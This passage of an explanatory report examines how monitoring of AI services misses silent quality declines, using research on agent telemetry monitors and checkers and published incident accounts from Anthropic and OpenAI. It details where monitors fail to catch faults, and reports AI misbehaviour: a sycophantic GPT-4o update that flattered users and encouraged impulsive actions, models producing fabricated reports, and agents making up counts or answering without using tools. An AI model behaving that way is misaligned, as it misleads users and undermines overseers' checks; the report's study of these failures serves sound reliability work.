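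The paper calls its argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", partly because it can be hard to decide where the ends are. In a live phone call, the ends are two people who can ask each other to repeat a lost word, so a short gap is better than a delay. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than speed. The shop also has to decide where the ends are. If its aim is for customers to send boots back in time, a correct reply that most customers misread is also a failure, and checking the reply against the policy page won't detect it.

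### Gray failure

In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and attributed most of them to components that were malfunctioning but had not stopped completely. They define a system as being in gray failure when at least one application that uses it detects a problem while the system's own detector reports that it is healthy.

| | Application finds no problem | Application finds a problem |
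|---|---|---|
| Detector reports health | No visible failure | Gray failure |
| Detector reports a fault | Early warning or false alarm | Ordinary failure, usually repaired soon |

In one Azure case, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost their network connections for reasons such as a driver bug. The detector relied on regular signals that each machine sent through its physical host computer. These signals didn't use the broken connection, so they kept arriving, and the detector reported that the machines were healthy until customers complained.

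Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several aspects of health instead of one regular signal, and sending test traffic along the paths that applications use. The shop's nightly test questions work like this test traffic. Huang and colleagues also recommend combining observations from many machines, because observations from several places may clearly show a fault that is invisible from one.

Gray failure describes a slow or partly broken service well, but it fits the stale policy less well. The Azure customers knew their machines had no network, whereas a customer who reads "30 days" has no reason to doubt it. For the first two weeks, neither the detector nor the application registers a problem.

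Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, extends the idea to language models and calls a system "fail-plausible" if it turns an internal error into believable false output. Wu runs a personal assistant made up of about 40 scheduled jobs and documented 22 incidents in eight weeks. In one, error messages got into the notes that a model was supposed to summarise. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it out as a routine digest.

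People reading the output found roughly 70% of Wu's silent failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests found almost none. This gap is partly due to how Wu chose the incidents, since a fault that a test caught early never became an incident. Wu also studied a single system with a single operator, so the 70% figure may not apply elsewhere.

### What a quiet alarm is worth

The layers are correlated in practice, which counts against treating them as independent. A failing server can slow replies, change tool use and make answers wrong at the same time, so an operational dashboard that shows no problems is some evidence that answers are correct, though it may be weak evidence.

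Suppose semantic faults occur on 5% of days, and an operational alarm goes off on 10% of those days and 2% of other days. Over 1,000 days, 50 have a semantic fault, and the alarm does not go off on 45 of them. It also does not go off on 931 of the 950 other days. The probability of a semantic fault on a day without an alarm is therefore 45 ÷ (45 + 931), or 4.6%, only slightly lower than the 5% for all days.

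A behavioural alarm should do better. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 days have a semantic fault, and the alarm goes off on 50% of those days and 5% of the others. The probability of a semantic fault on a day without an alarm is then 25 ÷ (25 + 902.5), or 2.7%. That still leaves about nine days a year with bad answers and no alarm.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

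odds of a fault on a quiet day = usual odds × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)

When false alarms are rare, an alarm's silence multiplies the odds of a semantic fault by roughly the share of such faults it misses, so an alarm that misses half of them at best roughly halves the odds. To bring the probability of a fault on a quiet day down to 0.5%, a behavioural alarm with the same 5% false alarm rate would have to catch about 91% of semantic faults.

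Alarms are more informative when they go off than when they don't. In this example, the probability of a semantic fault rises to 21% after an operational alarm and 34% after a behavioural one. It therefore makes sense to check more answers after an alarm, but to keep checking some when there isn't one.

These figures are invented, and a real shop would find the detection rate hard to measure because some faults go unnoticed. Suppose 100 days have semantic faults and the alarm catches 50 of them. If staff discover only 20 of the other 50, the shop would calculate a detection rate of 50 out of 70, or 71%, when the true rate is 50%.

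The correlation also depends on which kinds of faults are common. An alarm that caught most past faults because most came from server trouble may miss nearly all faults caused by outdated documents. Leest and colleagues, citing earlier studies, describe drift and data-quality metrics as only weakly correlated with actual losses in performance.

### What step telemetry catches

Two experiments with AI agents show how much monitors can find without checking whether answers are correct. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (August 2026), Dubey built a monitor that reads a summary of each step an agent takes. The summary includes operational and behavioural measurements: the wording of the output, how uncertain the model was about its tokens, the tool it used, the delay and any error.

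The study uses 2,823 recorded runs, of which 770 involved live agents with real tools. The agents used Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models are old. The Qwen and Llama models date from 2024 and were small even then, and the Gemini model dates from 2025.

Dubey trained the monitor only on healthy runs. A small neural network predicts what the next step should look like, and the monitor measures how far the actual step is from the prediction. It then keeps a running total:

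new total = max(0, old total + surprise − allowance)

Surprise is the size of the prediction error relative to healthy runs. A fixed allowance keeps the total near zero during normal operation. A single odd step has little effect, but several slightly odd steps in a row push the total over the alarm threshold. The monitor takes less than a thousandth of a second per step and doesn't need a second language model.

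Dubey deliberately introduced faults and measured the share that the monitor detected. The results varied a lot between the nine sets of runs with real tools:

| Fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% |
| The agent abruptly switches to another goal | 66–86% in four of the five sets that include it |
| A tool returns badly formatted data | 5–50% |
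| The search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor was good at detecting faults that change what an agent does, but poor at detecting faults that change only the information the agent works with. In the second group, the wrong-document fault is the most similar to the shop's stale policy, and in some sets the monitor never detected it.

Dubey then added measurements of content, such as whether a tool's result resembles the question. This raised the detection rate for content faults from 27% to 58% across ten sets. These measurements probably wouldn't help the shop, since an outdated passage about returns closely matches a question about returns. Dubey likewise concludes that no monitor of this kind can detect numbers that are wrong but plausible and well formed, and that finding them requires an external reference.

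For one type of task, Dubey did add references. One check recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the figures its tools returned, and another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. On the same runs, the results were:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
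| Telemetry monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs is the fairer test. On those runs, the checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the required calls, and raised no false alarms on 64 correct runs. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) found a similar difference. In its tests with deliberately introduced semantic faults, methods without a verifier returned wrong results unnoticed 13.2% to 17.6% of the time. Adding a verifier reduced this to zero on the fault types tested.

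Dubey's checks can also miss errors in the tools' results, because they use those results as the reference. If a tool returns an outdated price, the agent can add that price into a total correctly and pass the checks.

The checks also helped agents correct themselves. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered information and let it continue. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the right value, fixed 45% and raised the success rate across all 120 runs in the trial from 52% to 73%. Supplying the check's finding with its values fixed 36%, so the agents apparently benefited more from looking again than from being given the answer.

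Most of the faults in the study were artificial, and the monitor did worse on natural ones. Of 30 runs without introduced faults, 11 failed. In seven of these, the agent stopped without an answer, which a five-line program detected every time. In three others, the agent made up a count, and the monitor caught one. The monitor also has to learn what is normal for each system separately. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen agent and used it on a Llama agent, it did no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs.

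### A runtime monitor against random abstention

A monitor that can withhold answers will always reduce the number of wrong ones, because an agent that gives no answer can't give a wrong one. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) therefore compares a monitor with withholding the same number of answers at random. The revised version of the paper withdraws an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucinations in every model that called tools.

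The study covers 13 models working with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools:

- From OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o3-mini.
- From Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Models with downloadable weights, namely DeepSeek-V3, three sizes of Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B) and Hermes 3, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B.

All of them are old by now. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, and none is newer than 2025.

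The monitor uses simple rules and runs in about 7 microseconds. It withholds the answer if the agent has made two failed tool calls, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. Gurram tested it on five of the models. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 33.5% of answers in 600 tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

Withholding 33.5% of answers at random would have cut wrong answers from 55.8% to 37.1% of the total (55.8% × 0.665), so only about 4 points of the monitor's 23-point reduction came from choosing the right answers to withhold. On three of the open models, the monitor's choices were no better than random.

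Even the 4 points may not be real, because they depend on a crude way of marking answers. The benchmark's reference texts describe each task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the right answer, and the marking program looked for matching words. Gurram wrote a stricter checker that recalculates what the tools should have returned and compares it with the agent's calls and reply. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with word matching and 5.6% with the stricter checker. The model had usually written an answer without running any tool.

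The stricter checker also reversed the result for GPT-4o-mini. Among the tasks this checker could mark, the monitor withheld answers on 186. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of these wrong, while a random set of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the difference is noise, since two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of tasks, but there is no sign that the monitor can identify wrong answers.

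Another trial tested the independence argument almost directly. Gurram replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where every tool call in the altered run had a valid format, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

The monitor's rule about failed calls went off in 3.2% of 374 altered runs and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the change. Its detection rate therefore matched its false alarm rate within the margin of error, as expected when a fault leaves the monitor's evidence unchanged. If a customer asks for the temperature in London but the call requests Manchester, the weather tool still works normally. To find this fault, a checker would have to compare the city in the call with the city in the customer's question.

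Gurram's results depend on an unusual setup. The agents didn't see the required format for tool calls, so they made many formatting errors that a modern system would avoid. When Gurram showed them the format, most of these errors disappeared, and the monitor had even less to detect.

### Newer models and silent tool errors

A stronger model might notice a suspicious result without any outside check. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested this in November with seven open models and three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna). The agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The researchers made the catalogue's software mishandle the request, for example by ignoring a condition, and return a plausible number with the usual success status.

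The open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. The newer models were not much better, with rates from 59.0% to 89.4%, and Sol had the highest. The fault also occurs outside the laboratory, where 11 of the 15 public research databases the team tested silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request.

A monitor that had learned the normal pattern of responses raised an alarm slightly more often in healthy runs (6.2%) than in faulty ones (3.5%). A judge model given only the response did little better. Even when the researchers blocked every answer the judge rejected, 70.8% of runs with the open models still ended in a wrong count.

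The results changed when the software around the agent sent the catalogue extra queries. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total. If the shop has 400 orders and 120 have arrived, a search for orders that haven't arrived should find 280. A catalogue that ignores the condition returns 400 for both searches, which add up to 800 instead of 400. When the judge had this evidence, blocking the answers it rejected reduced wrong counts to 6.1%. Dip and colleagues' full method, which withholds any count that fails the test, reduced them to 1.7% for the open models and 0.5% for GPT-5.6.

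When the judge could only advise, its evidence was not enough to stop the open models from reporting 77.4% of the counts it had flagged. The full method prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. Under these faults, the open models' share of correct counts fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, though their accuracy on healthy runs was unchanged.

The extra questions give a reference to check answers against without anyone knowing the right count, but they too cover only part of the evidence. The researchers tried six new kinds of fault after finalising the method. With the method, 24.5% of answers were still wrong, compared with 61.1% without it. One fault made the catalogue match word stems instead of whole words. This miscounted both groups consistently, so the two counts still added up to the total and the test never detected the fault.

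## Documented cases of AI services that ran normally while quality fell

Researchers introduced most of the faults in those experiments deliberately. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published accounts of real faults in services that kept answering requests while the answers got worse. Neither company published its dashboards, so some of the readings in the tables below are inferred and marked as such.

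### Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The earliest fault was the routing error that Chauvin and colleagues cite. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. From August 5, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers.

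About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Even if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server, assuming each is routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Some users got a long run of bad answers while others got none, and their reports contradicted each other.

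The second fault began on August 25 with a misconfiguration of the servers that use Google's chips. A model gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on September 2.

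The third fault could remove the most likely token. Engineers had seen this in December 2024. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chips, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Two steps could then give different tokens the highest probability, which sometimes caused the model to drop the most likely one. The engineers added a workaround.

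On August 26, 2025, they released a proper fix for the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper compiler fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely ones, but with some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it returned completely wrong results.

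Suppose the support assistant has written "You have" and its probabilities for the next token are 90% for "14", 6% for "fourteen", 3% for "two" and 1% for "30". If the software loses "14", the other three share its probability in proportion to their own, and the chance of "30" rises from 1% to 10%. The reply is still fluent and no component reports an error.

This fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 consistent with it. Engineers never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too. They also switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

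Anthropic had checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says the evaluations missed the decline because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

The small share of requests affected would alone have made the routing error hard to find. If the wrong servers raised the share of failed test questions from 20% to 30%, the overall failure rate would rise only to 21.6% in the worst hour. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the shop's judge, an evaluation would need about 10,000 questions each before and after the change to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, it would need almost 4 million. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take about 290 questions per group. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations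 continuously on its production systems to catch such errors, which suggests that its earlier evaluations rarely went through the faulty route.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore couldn't examine many of the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

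Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted an early notice in which the company reported 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. He found the notice notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. On September 9, the company's status record, *Model output quality* (2025), stated when the Sonnet 4 fault had occurred. This was five weeks after the fault began and a few days after the main fix.

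| Layer | What it showed | What it could have shown (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Anthropic reports no alarm; readings were probably normal (inference) | Short requests arriving at servers meant for long ones |
| Behavioural | Anthropic reports no measurements | Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts |
| Semantic | Evaluations missed the decline; complaints rose | Lower test scores on some groups of servers than on others |

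Anthropic has since added a behavioural check, a test for unexpected characters, to its release process.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explained another decline in quality. This time the causes were in the application around the model and the company's API was unaffected, so the methods for detecting a changed model behind an API would presumably have found nothing.

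On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

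Anthropic had told users about the change in a dialog box. Fortune (2026) nevertheless said it was made quietly, and a company spokesperson replied that it was in the public list of updates. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost. In the same discussion, one user reported noticing the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and having lost perhaps a day's work. Anthropic tried to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium.

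The lower default was a deliberate trade-off, so whether it counts as a fault is debatable. Semantic tests had detected the loss, but the company underestimated how much it would matter to users. On an operational dashboard, shorter delays and fewer tokens would have looked like an improvement.

The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so on later turns the model has a record of why it edited a file or called a tool. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the cached prompt had expired, so the whole history had to be reprocessed, and a shorter history would cost less.

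The bug made the program delete old reasoning on every later turn as well. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the program also deleted the reasoning for the current task. Claude kept working with less and less record of its own decisions, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

The bug also left an operational trace, because each deletion changed the prompt so that it no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses explain why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. At the hypothetical prices used for the support assistant, 100,000 tokens of history cost 2 cents per call from the cache and 20 cents without it.

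An overall cache hit rate might still have hidden the problem. If 5% of requests came from affected sessions and their hit rate fell from 90% to 10%, the overall rate would fall only from 90% to 86%. Calculating the rate separately for sessions idle for an hour would have made the fault obvious.

The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

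On April 16, alongside its new Opus 4.7 model, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

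The 3% drop comes from one evaluation and doesn't describe all of Claude Code's work. A drop that small is also easy to miss. If a model passes 80% of tasks before the change and 77% after it, an evaluation needs about 2,900 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if both versions get the same tasks. A behavioural monitor would have shown shorter replies, which the company intended.

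The most detailed behavioural figures came from a customer, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to Claw Times, the average number of times Claude read code before editing it fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that caught behaviour such as stopping too early recorded no violations before March 8, then an average of 10 a day through the end of the month.

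TechRadar reports that Laurenzo linked the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that the update changed only the display, and that the missing text in stored transcripts was probably distorting the analysis. The missing text could distort estimates of how much Claude was reasoning, but it shouldn't affect a count of file reads. The timing of the decline fits the lower effort setting, but data from one team's work can't establish the cause.

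| Layer | What it showed | What it could have shown (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Shorter delays at medium effort in internal tests; users' limits ran out sooner | A low cache hit rate in sessions that had been idle |
| Behavioural | One customer's records showed fewer file reads before edits | The same shift across many customers |
| Semantic | Tests found a slight loss from lower effort and, at first, none from the length limit | The 3% drop before release, with the broader evaluations |

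### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Users' approval can be part of the problem. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

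OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, software scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

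As an invented example, suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for expected user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the candid reply gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If the weights are changed to count both equally, the same replies get 0.65 and 0.75, so training now favours flattery.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed test sets. A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results with those of the old one, suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation for it in its release process. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

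Both the training and the A/B tests relied on users' reactions, so the tests could measure approval accurately and still mislead OpenAI about quality. If people reward flattery, training on their reactions produces more of it, which then improves the test results. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

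| Layer | What it showed | What it could have shown (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | OpenAI reports no fault; readings were probably normal (inference) | Probably nothing, since serving flattery takes no special effort |
| Behavioural | Some expert testers noticed a change in tone and style | A rise in how often the model agreed with users' claims |
| Semantic | Evaluations looked good, and so did user approval, a proxy | Breaches of OpenAI's written rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy |

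Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as it should. They changed its system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

### Codex and its smaller faults

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a less clear-cut case. After complaints that it had got worse around September 15, 2025, engineers spent a week investigating, although neither their own use nor the main product metrics showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found several smaller causes but no single large one.

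When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. Performance fell in tests as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Some older hardware also performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

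Some users complained that tasks were taking longer, although OpenAI's latency measurements had improved. In a few of the sessions that users reported, the model kept retrying a task and allowed more time at each attempt. An extra attempt adds far more time than a faster response saves, so a task can take longer even when individual requests are faster.

OpenAI also improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it. This gave them the evidence Anthropic's engineers had lacked weeks earlier, but only for conversations that users chose to submit.

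| Layer | What it showed | What it could have shown (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | No general rise in latency | A rise in total time per task where the model kept retrying |
| Behavioural | A growing share of sessions used compaction | A rise in replies that switch language |
| Semantic | Staff noticed nothing at first; later tests found losses on older hardware and after compaction | The same losses earlier, with routine tests of each |

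The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a change in a version released on October 1 that made programs started by Codex run with different settings from those in the user's environment. Fitch found that the system then fell back to another way of working without an obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI's fix followed the next day. It is unclear how many complaints this fault explains, but it can't explain any from September.

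### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and gremlins. Users had complained in November 2025 that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation had shown a fault, and the increase did not seem alarming.

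Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time staff compared groups of users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses.

This led the researchers to the reward signal that had trained the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. During training, the habit also spread to responses generated without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own outputs reinforced it. The company retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

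| Layer | What it showed | What it could have shown (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | OpenAI reports no fault; readings were probably normal (inference) | Probably nothing |
| Behavioural | A large rise in two words, once staff counted them | The same rise soon after release, with routine word counts |
| Semantic | No evaluation pointed to the problem | Probably little, since an answer can mention a goblin and still be correct |

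Routine word counts could have detected the rise but might not have drawn attention to it. If "goblin" had appeared in 100 of a million replies before the release and 275 of a million after it, the z-score would have been about 9, which is significant even after correcting for testing 50,000 words. But a new model uses many words more or less often than the old one, so the same test would probably have flagged thousands of them, and someone would still have had to decide that "goblin" was worth investigating.

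### Who noticed first, and what the published cases leave out

| Fault | First to notice | From release to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude routing error | Users | 30 days |
| Claude corrupted tokens | Unclear; users were already complaining | 8 days |
| Claude lost its likeliest token | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5; users for Opus 3 | 9 days for Haiku 3.5; 17 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code's lower effort | Users | 34 days |
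| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Users | 15 days |
| Claude Code's length limit | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Expert testers, who sensed a problem before release | About 5 days |
| Codex's altered settings | A user | 100 days |
| Goblins | Users and a safety researcher | More than 4 months |

The way these cases became public could by itself explain why automated monitoring appears to work so rarely in the table. A company has little reason to publish an account of a fault that an alarm caught within minutes. Suppose alarms catch 95 of every 100 faults and users find the other five. If companies publish 1% of the faults caught by alarms and half of those found by users, users will have found about 72% of the published faults. The table also omits faults that nobody noticed.

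Companies also acknowledge some declines without explaining them in detail. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT Worse* reports that in January 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told developers the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2 while concentrating on technical skills. Status pages can be even less informative. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) did not give a cause or describe what was wrong with the answers. The page also combines availability across all models, customer tiers and types of error, which can hide a fault that affects only one group.

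All the cases in the table come from two companies, but Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, has described a similar problem with its GLM-5 models. Users reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks, according to OpenClawEco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. The service handles hundreds of millions of coding requests a day, so a fault in one in 10,000 would affect tens of thousands a day.

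Complaints are not reliable evidence of a fault either. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, while the company denied making significant changes after release. On October 24, 2026, Thariq Shihipar, who had just announced he was leaving the Claude Code team, asked on social media whether Opus 5.5 had become dumber. The post had more than 900,000 views by the next afternoon, and the complaint is unresolved.

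LiveNerf, an independent tracker, runs the same 78 questions on Opus 5.5 every day. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* notes that the tracker's results showed no change up to October 23, the day before the post. The tracker fixes the effort setting, so it would have missed the change that began the decline in March. If the model gets about half the questions right, chance could move a single day's score by up to 11 percentage points either way.

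The companies' explanations deserve some caution because their reputations are at stake. Anthropic published its second account about seven weeks after the first change, a delay that an outside executive pointed out to LeadDev. Fortune reported that users had felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. According to InfoQ (2026), some users also complained that the account did not address how Claude Code passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model. The accounts are still the best available evidence about the causes, since outsiders can't inspect the servers or the training.

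Many of the people who noticed these faults were programmers who used the tools for hours a day and could see when the code got worse. The shop's customers ask only one or two questions, so the shop can't count on them to report a wrong answer as quickly.

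## Whether operational, behavioural and semantic are the right divisions

The tables for Anthropic's and OpenAI's faults all had the same three rows, but other rows might have been more useful. Anthropic's routing error affected only some servers, so a table with a row for each part of the system would have shown the cause more directly. The word "layer" implies an order, with semantic monitoring at the top, but the basis for that order isn't obvious.

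### What "higher" means

Each layer depends only partly on the one below. A request that fails produces no reply to judge, but semantic monitoring doesn't depend on behavioural monitoring in the same way. The shop could check the support assistant's answers against its policies on the first day, before it has a baseline for any behavioural test.

Faults also travel in both directions. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, describe 11 layers at which AI systems can fail, from hardware up to agents. They point out that poor reasoning by an agent can strain the infrastructure beneath it. Suppose the support assistant misreads the result in 1% of its 30,000 order conversations and makes the lookup 50 times in each of them. Those 300 conversations produce 15,000 lookups, which increases the load on the order database by about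 half, so a semantic fault has caused an operational one. Lin and Zhang's numbering doesn't strictly follow dependence either, since they put data above models, although models learn from data.

The layers are better distinguished by how much interpretation they require, which generally increases from operational to semantic monitoring but also varies within each layer. Software can time a request without reading it, whereas judging an answer usually means understanding it. To count refusals, which is a behavioural check, a classifier has to recognise that "That's one for our returns team" declines to help. Comparing a quoted delivery date with the order record takes less interpretation, even though it is a semantic check that tests whether the answer is right.

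The order could also reflect how much money, computing and staff time each layer takes. *Detection, Response, and the Illusion of Control* describes semantic monitoring as expensive because it requires understanding what outputs mean. That is true of expert review, but at the invented prices used earlier, 200 known-answer questions cost only about a dollar a night. Twenty uncorrected drift tests take little computing, but they raise one false alarm a day on average. At half an hour per alarm, an engineer would spend 15 hours a month on them, probably more than it takes to keep the answer key up to date. Some behavioural measurements also use a lot of computing, and Naveed and colleagues list the amount needed to calculate embeddings for live traffic as an open problem.

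The layers differ mainly in what they compare measurements with. Operational monitoring uses technical limits, behavioural monitoring uses a baseline, and semantic monitoring uses a reference for what is correct. None of these comparisons ranks above another. The usual order of the layers is a fair guide to their average cost and difficulty, but a poor guide to what to set up first. A shop that followed that order would put off a one-dollar check that could catch the stale returns policy on the first night.

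### What other schemes divide

Schemes that use the same layer names can define them differently. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, describes four layers of observability: data, model, behavioural and semantic. It puts hallucinations in the behavioural layer, although finding one requires checking facts, which belongs to the semantic layer in the three-layer scheme.

Rao and colleagues instead divide monitoring by purpose, Naveed and colleagues by location in the system, and Kellogg and colleagues by the ability a model is using.

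| Division | Categories |
|---|---|
| By purpose | Functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance, large-scale impacts |
| By location | Preprocessing, inference, agent, serving infrastructure, application and business |
| By ability | Summarising, extracting information, classifying, answering questions, simplifying, translating, retrieving documents, enforcing safety rules |

The six purposes include matters that the three layers barely cover, such as whether a system obeys the law and whether it promotes human flourishing. Rao and colleagues drafted a list from 23 papers. They also gave the abstracts to three language models, then combined the results and revised them after workshop discussions. The prompt to the models suggested that about six categories should be enough, which may have influenced the final number.

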